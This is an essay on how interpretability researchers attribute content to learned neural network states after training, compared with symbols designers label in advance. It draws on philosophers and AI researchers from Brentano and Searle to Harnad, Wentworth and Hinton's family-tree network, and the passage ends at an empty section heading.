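# Interpreting Learned Systems After Training, or Designing Their Meanings In Advance

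## What it means for part of a system to represent something

A representation is a thing that stands for something else. A road map stands for a stretch of country, the needle of a fuel gauge stands for the level of petrol in a tank, and most cognitive scientists hold that some brain states stand for things around the animal. Symbolic AI, the dominant approach in the first decades of artificial intelligence, used structures that programmers wrote to stand for objects and facts. In a neural network, a training algorithm instead adjusts a very large number of weights until the network's outputs are good, and usually nobody decides beforehand what any internal state will stand for. Interpretability researchers then study the trained network and report, for example, that one part of it represents a curve and another represents a city.

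Whether such reports can be correct is partly an old question. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, traces its modern form to Franz Brentano, who in the nineteenth century identified "aboutness" as the peculiar feature of thoughts. A thought about a mountain in Tibet is inside the thinker, so something has to connect it to the mountain. Shea adds that philosophers have not agreed on what that is.

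### Vehicles, contents and errors

Philosophers distinguish a vehicle, the thing that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. The vehicle of a road map is a sheet of paper with lines on it, and its content is the roads. In a fuel gauge, the vehicle is the angle of the needle and the content is the amount of petrol. The word "vehicle" is useful partly because, as Martínez (2025) notes in *Mental Representation*, researchers can speak of a vehicle without deciding what content it carries, or whether it carries any.

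Now suppose the float in the tank sticks, and the needle points to half when the tank is empty. The gauge misrepresents, which means it represents something as so when it is not. Many philosophers think that nothing can represent unless it can also misrepresent. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* states this as "no possibility of misrepresentation, no representing." Shea says misrepresentation matters because people use correct representations to explain why behaviour succeeds and incorrect ones to explain why it fails. For example, certain cells in a rat's brain fire according to where the rat is, and if they fire for the wrong place, the rat sets off in the wrong direction and misses its food.

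Whether a gauge is wrong depends on what it represents. The stuck needle is wrong if it represents the petrol level but accurate if it represents the position of the float. The needle, float and wiring are the same in either case, so a list of the physical facts about the gauge at that moment does not include the fact that it is in error.

The gauge represents the petrol level because engineers built it to show petrol and printed E and F on the dial, and drivers read it accordingly. Its content is derived, meaning it has that content only because people use or interpret it that way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* makes the same point about words, pictures and signposts, which get their aboutness from the minds that produce them. Tree rings are a more awkward case because a forester can read a tree's age from them but, as Martínez observes, nothing in the tree does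 so.

The philosopher John Haugeland, quoted in the chapter *Mental Representation and Meaning*, argued that the word "horse" means an animal because English speakers mean that animal by it, but that the same explanation cannot work for the speakers' thoughts without circularity. So it seems that some states must have original rather than derived content, which they have independently of anyone's interpretation. A driver's belief that there is enough petrol to get home is a typical example. Philosophers disagree about which phenomena have original content, and a learned state in a neural network is a hard case. It might be like the tree rings, which have meaning only once a researcher interprets them, or more like the cells in the rat, which guide the animal whether or not anyone is recording from them.

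### A variable named WOLF and a learned direction

A programmer can get a computer to recognise wolves by writing a rule that sets the variable WOLF to true if an animal has grey fur, pointed ears and a long muzzle. WOLF is a designed representation, a structure whose intended content a designer fixed before the program ran. Anyone can find out what it is supposed to stand for by reading the code or asking the programmer, though philosophers dispute whether the label gives the symbol any meaning for the machine itself.

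In the second case, an engineer trains a neural network on photographs that people have labelled with animal names. The labels specify what the network should output but nothing about its intermediate states, so a researcher has to examine those states to find out what they represent.

The researcher looks at activations, the numbers that the network computes internally for a given input. A layer with three units might produce the activations (2, 0, 5) for one photograph, though a real layer has hundreds or thousands of units. She can study a single unit or a direction, which is a fixed set of weights, one for each unit. To measure how strongly the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) is present, she multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results: 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 0 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.2. If the score passes some threshold, she counts the direction as active on that photograph.

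Suppose a researcher finds a direction in an image classifier that is active on wolf photographs, and writes "wolf" beside it in her notes. This is a post-hoc content attribution, a claim about what a learned state represents, made after studying the trained system. She then sorts the photographs by background. In this invented example, the direction is active on 95% of photographs of wolves in snow, 90% of photographs of snow without wolves, and 15% of photographs of wolves on grass.

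Her first impression depended heavily on how many of the wolves in her album stood in snow. If nine in ten did, the direction would be active on 87% of her wolf photographs (0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 15%) and would look like a decent wolf detector. If only one in ten did, it would be active on 23%. Adding a wolf to a snowy scene raises the rate by 5 points, from 90% to 95%, whereas moving a wolf from grass to snow raises it by 80, from 15% to 95%.

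So perhaps the direction means "snow". The table shows how often it would be wrong under each reading, assuming the grassy scenes contain no snow. It counts as an error any case where the direction is inactive when the thing is present or active when it is absent.

| Photographs | Direction active | Errors if it means "wolf" | Errors if it means "snow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolves in snow | 95% | 5% | 5% |
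| Snow without wolves | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Wolves on grass | 15% | 85% | 15% |

"Snow" gives far fewer errors than "wolf", but having the fewest errors does not make something the content. "White ground in the lower half of the picture" might do better than "snow", and "whatever makes this direction active" would give no errors at all, so the direction could never misrepresent anything. Philosophers call the difficulty of excluding contents of the form "A or B or anything else that sets it off" the disjunction problem. The strongest correlation is not a safe guide to content either. Shea points out that an animal may rely on a signal that only slightly raises the chance that a predator is near, because missing a predator could be fatal. The signal could be about predators even though it is usually a false alarm. By the same reasoning, a direction with a 90% false-alarm rate might still represent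 wolves, though very badly.

"Snow" fits the three figures much better than "wolf" does, so I doubt that the direction means "wolf". But both readings go beyond the figures, and each needs an account of what would make it true. Philosophers call such an account a theory of content. It specifies which facts make a state represent one thing rather than another.

### What researchers do to a network

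Three methods come up constantly in the evidence for such claims.

A probe is a small model trained to predict a property from another network's activations. To probe for wolves, a researcher collects one layer's activations for many photographs, labels the photographs that contain a wolf, and fits a model, usually a weighted sum of the activations, to separate the two groups. If the probe predicts well on new photographs, information about wolves is available in that layer in a simple form. But if nearly every wolf in the training photographs stands in snow, the probe can score well by detecting snow. Even a probe that does detect wolves doesn't show whether the network uses that information.

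In an intervention, a researcher changes a network's activations to see how its output changes. In the three-unit example, she can remove the direction by subtracting 5.2 times (0.6, 0, 0.8) from (2, 0, 5), which leaves (−1.12, 0, 0.84), a state with a score of zero on that direction. She then runs the rest of the network from there. She could also add the direction to the activations from a photograph of an empty field, or copy in activations from another photograph. If the classifier's confidence in "wolf" falls when she removes the direction, the direction contributes to that answer. The direction could still mean "snow" rather than "wolf", because a network can use snow as a clue to wolves.

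A sparse autoencoder is a model trained to rewrite activations as a weighted sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Each item is a direction, and for any one photograph nearly all of them have a weight of zero. Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require researchers to guess the property in advance. A researcher names each item after looking at the photographs on which it is most active, but she still has to justify the claim that the item represents what the name describes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) also notes that the number of items and how fine-grained they are depend on researchers' own choices, and that researchers have no principled way to decide between the results.

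Engineers can also name the concepts first and then train a layer to carry values for them, a design known as a concept bottleneck.

### "Feature" and "representation"

Interpretability researchers often describe what they find as features, but the word has caused confusion because they use it both for parts of a network and for properties of its input. The post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from two influential papers. In one, on circuits in image networks, Chris Olah and colleagues (2020) wrote that "Features are connected by weights", which makes a feature something inside the network. The same paper also mentions neurons that recognise dog-related features such as heads, and those heads are outside the network. In the other, Nelson Elhage and colleagues (2022) mostly use the word for properties of the input, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve,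 but sometimes for directions or neurons.

Williams and colleagues, who credit the diagnosis to an earlier piece by Iwan Williams, describe this as an equivocation between vehicle and content. Asking about each separately avoids the confusion. The question about content is whether an image network represents dogs or only fluffy-looking things. The question about vehicles is whether a single unit or a direction across many units carries that content, and in which layer. "We found a wolf feature" combines a claim about the vehicle with a claim about its content. In the invented case, the researcher has found a vehicle, or at least a candidate for one, but she has not established that its content is wolves.

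One commenter on the post thought this ambiguity was fairly harmless, since in both senses a feature is one part of a decomposed whole. The commenter saw a subtler confusion between features that researchers find by their local statistics and features they find by their effect on the entire computation. This second distinction matters just as much for the word "representation", which different disciplines use to make claims of very different strength.

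In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort uses of the word "represent" into three levels. At the first, a state represents whatever it carries information about. Any non-constant function of the input counts, so every hidden layer of a network represents the input image, and a person's heart rate represents their excitement. This usage is common in machine learning. The second level also requires the information to be relevant to some goal, or to be in a form the system could readily exploit. According to Baker and colleagues, the standard test in neuroscience and machine learning is whether a simple weighted sum can decode the information. At the third level, the system must use the state, meaning that the state causally affects what happens downstream. Many philosophers and some neuroscientists reserve the word for such states, and the natural evidence for such use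 comes from intervening on the state.

At the first level, the wolf direction easily qualifies as representing wolves, snow, white pixels and anything else it reliably correlates with. A snowy hillside without a wolf could not show that claim to be mistaken. Baker and colleagues illustrate this limit with a person wearing prism glasses, which shift or flip the image entering the eyes. The wearer's visual states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's, but the wearer reaches to the wrong side of a cup. Correlation alone gives no grounds for saying that those states misrepresent the cup's position.

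Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels, and for many engineering purposes the loose sense is enough. An engineer who reuses one network's activations to train another needs the information to be present in a convenient form, but does not need to know what the first network did with it. Problems arise when a result obtained in the loose sense is reported in the strict one. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that machine learning applies "representation" to any intermediate pattern of activations, but suspect that people chose the word because they assume the patterns function as representations. They use the narrower sense, in which a representation is an internal component whose function is to encode information about something external and so to drive appropriate behaviour. This report does the same, except where a source plainly intends the looser sense.

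### Three separate questions

Disputes about learned states tend to mix three questions, and a person can consistently answer yes to one and no to another.

Martínez calls the question of whether a state has content at all the "representational status question" and separates it from the question of which content the state has. Shea thinks a theory must answer both together. Someone who believes that networks have only derived content will say that the wolf direction meant nothing before the researcher wrote in her notebook, while someone who ties content to use may say that it meant something as soon as training gave it a role in the classifier's answers.

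Even if the direction does have content, we may not be able to find out what it is. Shea distinguishes what gives a representation its content from how we can tell what that content is. The direction might in fact mean "snow" even though no available experiment can distinguish that from "white ground". Or we could do all the experiments, record every response and effect, and still find several contents equally well supported because nothing in the system determines which is correct. Philosophers call this second situation indeterminacy, and more data of the same kind would not resolve it.

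Whether an attribution is good enough also depends on its purpose. Williams and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a way of dividing a network into parts by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and that different divisions may suit different aims, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception. Researchers can judge labels the same way. If an intervention has shown that the direction contributes to the answer "wolf", the label "snow" helps an engineer predict where the classifier is likely to go wrong. She can expect it to miss wolves in summer and report wolves on ski slopes where there are none. The label would be just as useful to her if the strictly correct content were "white ground". A conservation officer who wants to use the same direction to count wolves should not rely on the label "wolf", even if a philosophical theory supports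 it, because the direction is active on nine in ten snowy photographs with no wolf in them.

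## Whether a designer's label gives a symbol its meaning

A programmer who names a variable WOLF does not have to search her program for the part that is about wolves, because she put it there. The researcher with the trained network had to find a part that might represent something, guess what it represented, and defend that guess against alternatives such as "snow" and "white ground". If a designer's decision is enough to settle what a symbol means, symbolic programs avoid most of this difficulty.

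### What a designer knows in advance

Suppose a sheep farmer has an alarm program with two rules. The first classifies anything with grey fur, pointed ears and a long muzzle as a wolf. The second triggers a siren when a wolf is in the field. A shepherd sees an animal, calls it A7, and types in four facts: GREY-FUR(A7), POINTED-EARS(A7), LONG-MUZZLE(A7) and IN-FIELD(A7). The program compares its rules with this list. A7 meets all three conditions of the first rule, so the program adds WOLF(A7) to the list. WOLF(A7) and IN-FIELD(A7) satisfy the second rule, so the program adds ALARM and the siren sounds.

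Now suppose A7 is the neighbour's husky. The programmer can say which line is false, WOLF(A7), and which rule produced it. She has four advantages over the researcher with the network:

- She knows which items are the symbols. WOLF is one, and the third bit of some memory cell is not.
- She knows how they combine. If she replaces A7 with A8, she gets the same claim about a different animal.
- She knows what each symbol is meant to stand for.
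- She therefore knows what counts as an error. She meant "wolf" and not "wolf or husky", so the husky is a mistake. Her decision deals with the disjunction problem in one stroke.

Newell and Simon gave the most ambitious statement of this way of building machines in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, published in 1976. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine containing physical patterns called symbols, structures of symbols called expressions, and processes that create, modify, reproduce and destroy expressions. WOLF(A7) is an expression in this sense. Their physical symbol system hypothesis is that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." By "necessary" they meant that any generally intelligent system will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. By "sufficient" they meant that people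 could organise any large enough system of this kind to show general intelligence.

Newell and Simon offered this as an empirical hypothesis, comparable to the claim that all living things consist of cells. As evidence, they pointed to two decades of programs that solved puzzles, played chess and handled some natural language. They also cited programs that modelled how people solve problems, such as their General Problem Solver, and they drew many of its mechanisms from records of people thinking aloud. They stressed that programs are open to inspection. "Neither machines nor programs are black boxes", they wrote, and they argued that looking at the code after a few runs is often enough to find a flaw.

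The hypothesis is about intelligence and could be true even if labels contributed nothing to the meaning of symbols. Newell and Simon's account of meaning does not mention labels. They say an expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. Their clearest examples are inside the machine. In list processing, a technique from 1956, one list holds the address of another, and the program uses the address to reach it. Some colleagues were baffled and asked where the actual data were, since every symbol seemed to lead only to more symbols.

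By this definition ALARM designates the siren, because the program can use it to make the siren sound. It is less clear what WOLF designates, because the program's behaviour depends on wolves, by way of the shepherd's typing, but depends on huskies in exactly the same way. Newell and Simon's definition explains how a symbol can be connected to something, but not why applying WOLF to a husky is a mistake. The programmer still needs to appeal to her intention to explain that, and critics of labels argue that this intention doesn't belong to the program.

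Their case has three premises:

1. A program handles symbols by their form alone, so consistent renaming changes nothing that it does.
2. Handling symbols by their form is not enough for understanding what they are about.
3. Links between symbols do not connect any of them to the world.

If all three are true, anything a label adds exists only in the minds of the people who read it, and the symbol has only derived content.

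### Renaming every symbol

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott accused AI researchers of fooling themselves with the names they gave parts of their programs, which he called wishful mnemonics. In the central passage, quoted in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), he wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop of his program "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question "until proven innocent" and is most likely to mislead himself. McDermott said the researcher should instead call the loop "G0034" and see whether he can still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding.

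The farmer's program is small enough to put through the whole test.

| As the programmer wrote it | After renaming |
|---|---|
| If GREY-FUR(x), POINTED-EARS(x) and LONG-MUZZLE(x), add WOLF(x) | If G1(x), G2(x) and G3(x), add G4(x) |
| If WOLF(x) and IN-FIELD(x), add ALARM | If G4(x) and G5(x), add G6 |
| Facts: GREY-FUR(A7), POINTED-EARS(A7), LONG-MUZZLE(A7), IN-FIELD(A7) | Facts: G1(K7), G2(K7), G3(K7), G5(K7) |
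| Program adds: WOLF(A7), ALARM | Program adds: G4(K7), G6 |

The computer goes through the same steps in both columns. Someone who sees only the right-hand column can work out that three conditions together are enough for G4, and that G4 and G5 together lead to G6, but she cannot tell that the rules concern wolves. They could be rules for school nurses, in which fever, cough and rash together make a case of measles, and a case of measles in a classroom means a call to the health office. She could learn more by following the wire from G6 to the siren, but that information would come from the wire and not from the column.

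The test shows that the letters W-O-L-F don't affect how the program runs, but it doesn't show that the symbol lacks content. All names are arbitrary, including the meaningful ones that people use. A French programmer would have written LOUP, and nobody would conclude that her program was about something else. If a symbol's content comes from its causes or from its role in the program, G4 has the same content as WOLF. McDermott's wording allows for this, since a researcher might succeed in showing that G0034 implements part of understanding. His complaint was about the burden of proof, and he ended the paper by saying that most AI workers "are responsible people" who produce good work in a difficult field.

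Misleading names can do practical harm. Carl Hewitt designed the programming language PLANNER for AI problems. In *Why Conniving is Better than Planning*, Sussman and McDermott complained that users were misled by its basic operations, which had "powerful names whose power is only superficial." A programmer who trusted such a name would expect the operation to do more than it could.

The habit extends beyond symbolic programs. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* finds it in talk of the "goal" of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and in benchmarks named after reading comprehension or language understanding that do not measure those abilities in general. A researcher who writes "wolf" beside a direction in her notebook runs the same risk, but she has one advantage over the programmer, because she knows the direction had no name until she gave it one.

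### The man in the room

McDermott left open whether a renamed program could show understanding. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued that no program could understand just by being the right program. His example was the work of Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burnt to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Most people would say he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't mention whether he did. Schank's programs could give the same answer using stored information about restaurants.

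Searle imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of writing in Chinese, which he cannot read. Following rules in English, he matches the characters by shape and hands out more characters. He does not know that the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call what he hands out answers, and these are as good as a native speaker's, even though he does not understand a word of the story.

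Searle argues that because he runs the program and understands no Chinese, running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so he concludes that it does not understand Chinese either. Programs, he writes, have "only a syntax but no semantics", that is, rules for handling shapes but no meanings for the shapes. He thinks a computer seems to be dealing with hamburgers only because its programmers and users interpret its symbols that way. On this view, the symbols have derived content, like the fuel gauge. The labels in his story fit this view, since "script" and "story" are the outsiders' words, and he would do exactly the same thing if they had called the batches "recipe" and "weather report".

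Searle first discusses the systems reply. Its defenders say that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise all the rules and work outdoors. He would then contain the entire system and still understand nothing, so "neither does the system", because it is only a part of him. This step is weak because a whole can lack a property that one of its parts has: a man is not a pump, although his heart is. Searle's better response is to ask what reason there is, apart from the system's good answers, to believe that it understands. He adds that his stomach can also be described as processing information, but nobody thinks that it understands anything.

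Answering the question about labels does not require settling the dispute. Defenders of the systems reply disagree with Searle about whether a program can understand, but they attribute understanding to the organisation of the whole system, which would be the same under any names. They give no reason to think that the designer's words help the program understand.

The robot reply bears more directly on content. It says that if the computer were inside a robot with a camera and moving limbs, its symbols would have causes and effects in the world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* connects this reply with causal theories of reference, which hold that a word refers to a thing because of causal links between them. Searle points out that anyone who makes this reply has given up the claim that symbol manipulation is sufficient by itself. He then imagines himself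 inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and still only matches shapes.

But the man's ignorance is a poor test of whether the symbols have content. Many cognitive scientists are willing to say that the rat's position cells represent places, even though the cells have no knowledge of the maze. Understanding requires more than content does, so a symbol inside the robot could have original content even if nothing in the robot understood it. Searle denies that the robot has any intentional states. He thinks brains produce them through their particular causal powers, and that whether other materials could have the same powers is an empirical question, so he does not rule out a thinking machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes his target as functionalism,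 the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role rather than by the material that plays that role.

The second premise therefore holds in a limited form. Searle gives good reason to think that a program considered purely as rules for manipulating shapes does not supply its own meanings, but he does not show that symbols with the right connections to the world would lack meaning.

### A dictionary with no pictures

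*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) addresses what those connections would have to be. Harnad asks how a symbol's meaning could belong to the system itself and not be "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". Under his strict definition of a symbol system, explicit rules combine arbitrary tokens purely according to their shape, and the whole system can be interpreted consistently as being about something. The farmer's program meets this definition. But a system that people can interpret, such as a book, need not have any meaning of its own.

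Harnad's example is a Chinese dictionary with all its definitions in Chinese. Someone who knows no Chinese looks up a word, finds a string of other characters, looks those up, and finds more. She might just manage to learn Chinese this way as a second language, since people who decipher ancient scripts do something similar by drawing on a first language and on experience of the world. Harnad thinks that learning Chinese as a first language this way would be impossible, even with access to all of Chinese literature. His claim bears on today's dispute over whether models trained only on text can have grounded representations.

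The symbol WOLF is in the same position. The program connects it with GREY-FUR, POINTED-EARS and LONG-MUZZLE, and the programmer could connect GREY-FUR with COLOUR, HAIR and a hundred other symbols. This would make the program more useful, but each new rule is another dictionary entry. Harnad describes how easily programmers lose sight of this. A program may describe a scene and answer sensible questions about it, and then turn out to have no information that a telephone still exists after someone hangs up and leaves the room, because the programmer never thought to write that down. While the answers were good, the programmer was reading his own knowledge into the symbols.

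Harnad says symbolists usually reply that symbols get their meaning when somebody connects the system to the world "in the right way", a view he associates with the philosopher Jerry Fodor. He does not deny this, but he objects that finding the right way is almost the entire problem. If every entry in the Chinese dictionary already had such a connection to the world, a learner would hardly need the definitions.

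Harnad's own remedy starts with the senses. When a person looks at a horse, the light leaves a shape on the retina, and Harnad proposes that the mind keeps analogue copies of such shapes, which he calls iconic representations. These are enough for judging whether two horses look alike, but not for recognising something as a horse, because the shapes of horses, mules and donkeys blend into each other. To recognise a horse, the system also needs detectors that keep only the features that reliably separate horses from similar things. The system learns most of these detectors from experience, and Harnad suggests using a neural network to learn them. It then attaches the name "horse" to whatever the detector picks out.

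Once some names are grounded in this way, others can inherit their grounding. If "horse" and "stripes" each have a detector, the system can define "zebra" as "horse" and "stripes", and someone who has never seen a zebra could use that definition to recognise one. This answers the dictionary problem without requiring a detector for every word. Harnad argues that a system that only produces "horse" in front of horses does not yet have a meaningful symbol, because it cannot combine the name with others to make statements. He asks that the system combine its symbols systematically and also pass a behavioural test, in which it must discriminate, identify and describe everything they refer to. Even then, he says, there is no guarantee that it has subjective meaning.

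This remedy relies on a learned network for the hardest part, so design doesn't make interpretation unnecessary. Suppose the farmer replaces the shepherd with a camera and trains a detector to supply WOLF(x). The detector may respond to snow, as the direction in the image classifier seemed to. The symbol would keep its name and its place in the rules, and the programmer would still mean wolves by it, but snow would set off the siren. Someone would have to study the detector after training to find this out. The same problem can arise in modern networks with layers trained to represent named concepts.

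Harnad also gives a simpler reply to his own argument, which is that grounding is a problem for people who want to model minds but not, strictly speaking, for AI in general. If an automated dictionary gives the right translations, its symbols don't need to mean anything to it, just as derived content is enough for a fuel gauge.

### Wentworth's sprinkler

Harnad was writing about minds, but the AI safety researcher John Wentworth made a similar argument about interpretability. In a forum post, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, he objects to the common belief that logical, probabilistic and causal models are easy to interpret while neural networks are not. His example is a diagram of the kind the computer scientist Judea Pearl uses. In it, the season affects whether it rains and whether someone runs the sprinkler, either of these can make the sidewalk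 wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery.

For example, suppose that on any day in one season there is a 20% chance of rain and, independently, a 50% chance that the sprinkler runs, and that the sidewalk is wet if at least one happens. The chance of a dry sidewalk is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of a wet one is 0.6. If the sidewalk is wet, the chance that it rained is 0.2 / 0.6, or about 33%. If we then learn that the sprinkler was on, the chance of rain falls back to 20%, because the sprinkler would have wet the sidewalk whether or not it rained.

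Wentworth points out that the mathematics in this garden example would work equally well for sleep. If "rain" becomes "hot bedroom", "sprinkler" becomes "no exercise" and "wet sidewalk" becomes "bad night", then the chance that the bedroom was hot is 33% after a bad night, and it falls to 20% when we learn that the sleeper took no exercise. If the labels are random strings, the model has the same structure and numbers but looks much less interpretable.

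Wentworth anticipates the complaint that this is unfair, since nobody built the model to connect its variables to the world. He agrees, but he thinks that making this connection is what interpretability is. When researchers find a unit in a network that responds robustly to trees, they count it as a success because they have linked something inside the network to something outside it. The equivalent task for a causal model is to remove the labels and work out from the system what each variable corresponds to. He claims that we are no better at this for a node named "tree" than for a unit in a network. He suggests that the lack of labels in deep learning may be lucky, because it makes our ignorance obvious.

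One commenter, who works on program synthesis (the automatic writing of programs), replied that readable alternatives already exist. Researchers have built decision trees that approximate neural networks, and a person can trace any decision through the tree one branch at a time. Another reader doubted that this would work for large models. Someone might be able to trace a single answer through a tree that approximated a large language model and still have no idea what the tree would do in a new situation.

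A third commenter thought the two sides were discussing different questions. One is how a model's parts work together to produce its output, where decision trees have a clear advantage. The other is whether anything makes the labels on those parts correspond to features of the world, where the advantage is much smaller. This seems right, and it explains why each side could feel the other had missed the point. Someone can follow every step from G1 to G6 in the farmer's program without knowing that any of it is about wolves.

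Wentworth then extended his argument to large programs written by people. Their variables often drift away from what they are supposed to represent, and he thinks many ordinary bugs are cases of this. But he accepted that, among systems of equal size, the problem is much worse in those generated automatically. His critics replied that this makes learned systems less interpretable. One of them added that a human mistake is easier to fix than a mismatch produced by a process nobody can follow. Wentworth answered that the comparison has to be between systems that solve the same problems. He argued that nobody could write by hand a logical model that does what deep learning does, so a computer would have to generate it, and its variables would then be as obscure as a network's.

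A later reviewer of the post framed the disagreement in terms of size. If a probabilistic program solves a problem with 5 unlabelled parameters and a network needs 5,000, the program is plainly easier to interpret. If the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is interpretable in any useful sense. The reviewer thought that Wentworth's point was true and important but his title was too strong, and that he should have claimed only that logical and probabilistic systems can be inscrutable too. This verdict is fair, because Wentworth shows that labels do not make a model interpretable, but small models can be readable for reasons other than their labels.

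### What the designer keeps

The programmer still knows which items are her symbols and how they combine, because these are facts about the code that renaming does not affect. This knowledge is very useful in practice, since a researcher studying a network has to establish both by experiment and may get them wrong. But it is harder to maintain as a program grows. With a billion generated rules, a person could still read any one rule but could not keep track of how they work together.

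She also still knows what she intended WOLF to stand for. That intention is enough for derived content, but it is no evidence that the symbol is active when wolves are present. Two programmers can also intend different things by the same symbol. Suppose a second programmer loses some lambs to coyotes and loosens the first rule to include them, but keeps the name WOLF. When a coyote sets off the siren, the first programmer will call it a false alarm and the second will say the program is working. The code is the same whichever of them is right, and they can only settle the matter by agreeing on what they want the alarm to do.

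So the standard of error also remains, but it belongs to the people who use the program. Whether the program itself misrepresents the coyote depends on whether WOLF has any original content, and neither the label nor the rules settle that. The agreed standard still gives the users an advantage over the network researcher, who has no such decision to consult when she asks whether her direction is wrong about a snowy hillside. But they still have to observe the animals to find out how often the alarm meets the standard.

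## How content came to be read into networks after training

The programmer of the sheep farmer's alarm decided what information about wolves the alarm needed before she wrote any rules. People who train neural networks usually work in the opposite order. They choose a task and some examples, let a learning procedure adjust the weights, and then look inside the network to find out what it has learned. Researchers were doing this in the 1980s, and the objections they met still apply to claims about much larger networks.

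### Clark's reversal

David Marr, who studied vision, was an influential defender of the older order. In 1982 he distinguished three levels of explanation for an information-processing device, using a cash register as one example. The computational level covers what the device does and why. A cash register adds prices, and addition is the right operation because the order in which a shopper unloads the basket should not change the bill. The algorithmic and representational level covers how the device does this, for example with decimal numerals and a rule for carrying. The implementational level covers the physical parts, such as gears or transistors.

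Marr thought a complete explanation needed all three levels but, as Cooper and Peebles (2015) note, he gave priority to the computational one. French and Thomas (2015), in *Interactive Effects of Explicit Emergent Structure*, describe his method as top-down. A scientist using it first works out what a system must compute, then designs a procedure, and only then considers the hardware.

In *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990), the philosopher Andy Clark argued that network research upsets this order. He starts from the idea of a competence theory, which describes the abstract structure of a solution to a problem, as a linguist's grammar does. Classical cognitive scientists expected a mind or program to work by drawing, explicitly or tacitly, on the knowledge set out in such a theory. Connectionists, as network researchers were called, have no such theory to write in. They train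 a network until it performs the task and then study it to find which general principles describe what it does, so the high-level account comes last.

An account of a network given after training can be true in two ways. On the view Clark calls "Newtonian", which he takes from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, the competence theory describes an idealised part of the network's behaviour, but the network does not produce that behaviour by knowing the theory. Newton's laws likewise describe many motions very well although the underlying physics is different. On what Clark calls a "rogue" view, there are two systems, or two aspects of one system, and one of them does embody the theory. So "the network knows the rule" may summarise the network's outputs or describe its internal workings, and good performance is compatible with both.

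In a later paper, *Minimal Rationalism*, Clark stressed how little a network needs to start with. Its initial weights can be random, so they need not contain any symbols for it to combine, and it can still learn from examples and handle new cases. The designer chooses the number of units, their arrangement in layers and the learning rule, and may choose the order of the examples, but none of these choices assigns a meaning to a particular internal state.

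### The family-tree network

Network researchers had sometimes fixed those meanings in advance. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) explains that many earlier networks generalised sensibly because the experimenter had given similar patterns of activity to similar concepts. Hinton wanted the network to choose the patterns itself. He used back-propagation, a procedure that compares a network's output with the desired output and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The procedure became widely known that year through a short article in *Nature*, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), which also reports Hinton's experiment.

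The task used two family trees with the same shape, one English and one Italian, each with twelve people. The lecture *Learning to predict the next word* describes the English tree, in which Christopher and Penelope marry and have two children, Arthur and Victoria. Colin is Victoria's son. The network received a person and one of twelve relationships, such as "Colin" and "aunt", and had to turn on the units for the right people, here Jennifer and Margaret.

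The input layer had one unit for each of 24 people and 12 relationships. The person units fed into a group of only 6 hidden units, and the relationship units fed into another 6. Both groups fed into a central layer of 12 units, then a layer of 6, and finally 24 output units, one for each person. The researchers trained the network on 100 of the 104 questions from the two trees, going through the set 1,500 times, and it then answered the other four correctly. Four questions are a very small test, but the network could not have passed it by recalling which people had appeared together in training. Fermat's Library's *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, an annotated copy of the paper, points out that the first person in a test question had appeared in training only with people other than the right answer, so the simple correlation between the two is negative.

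To find out what the network had learned, the researchers looked at the weights from the 24 units representing people to each of the 6 hidden units. Only one person unit was on at a time, so these weights, together with a constant, determined how each hidden unit responded to each person. One hidden unit mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another varied with a person's generation, and a third with the branch of the family. No input or output unit stood for any of these properties.

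Knowing that Colin is English narrows his possible aunts from 24 people to 12. An aunt is one generation up, which leaves 6, and female, which leaves 3: Jennifer, Margaret and his mother Victoria. The labels "nationality", "generation" and "branch" therefore explain much of the answer, but they don't supply the information needed to rule out Victoria. Since most of the hidden units ignored nationality, the network gave Colin and his Italian counterpart Alfonso similar patterns, so what it learned about one could help with the other.

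The analysis assumed that single units carried the content and that ordinary facts about families were the right terms for describing it. After every adjustment during training, the researchers reduced each weight by 0.2%, partly to make the weights easier to interpret. A weight that the learning procedure never reinforced would have shrunk to about 5% of its size after 1,500 adjustments (0.998 to the power of 1,500), so large weights had survived because they helped to reduce errors. Unlike a correlation alone, this is some evidence that the network used the information its units carried.

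Rumelhart and colleagues said that the learning procedure must decide when the hidden units should be active, and that this "amounts to deciding what these units should represent". But, as with the wolf direction, the conditions under which a unit is active do not fully determine what it represents.

### NETtalk's vowels and consonants

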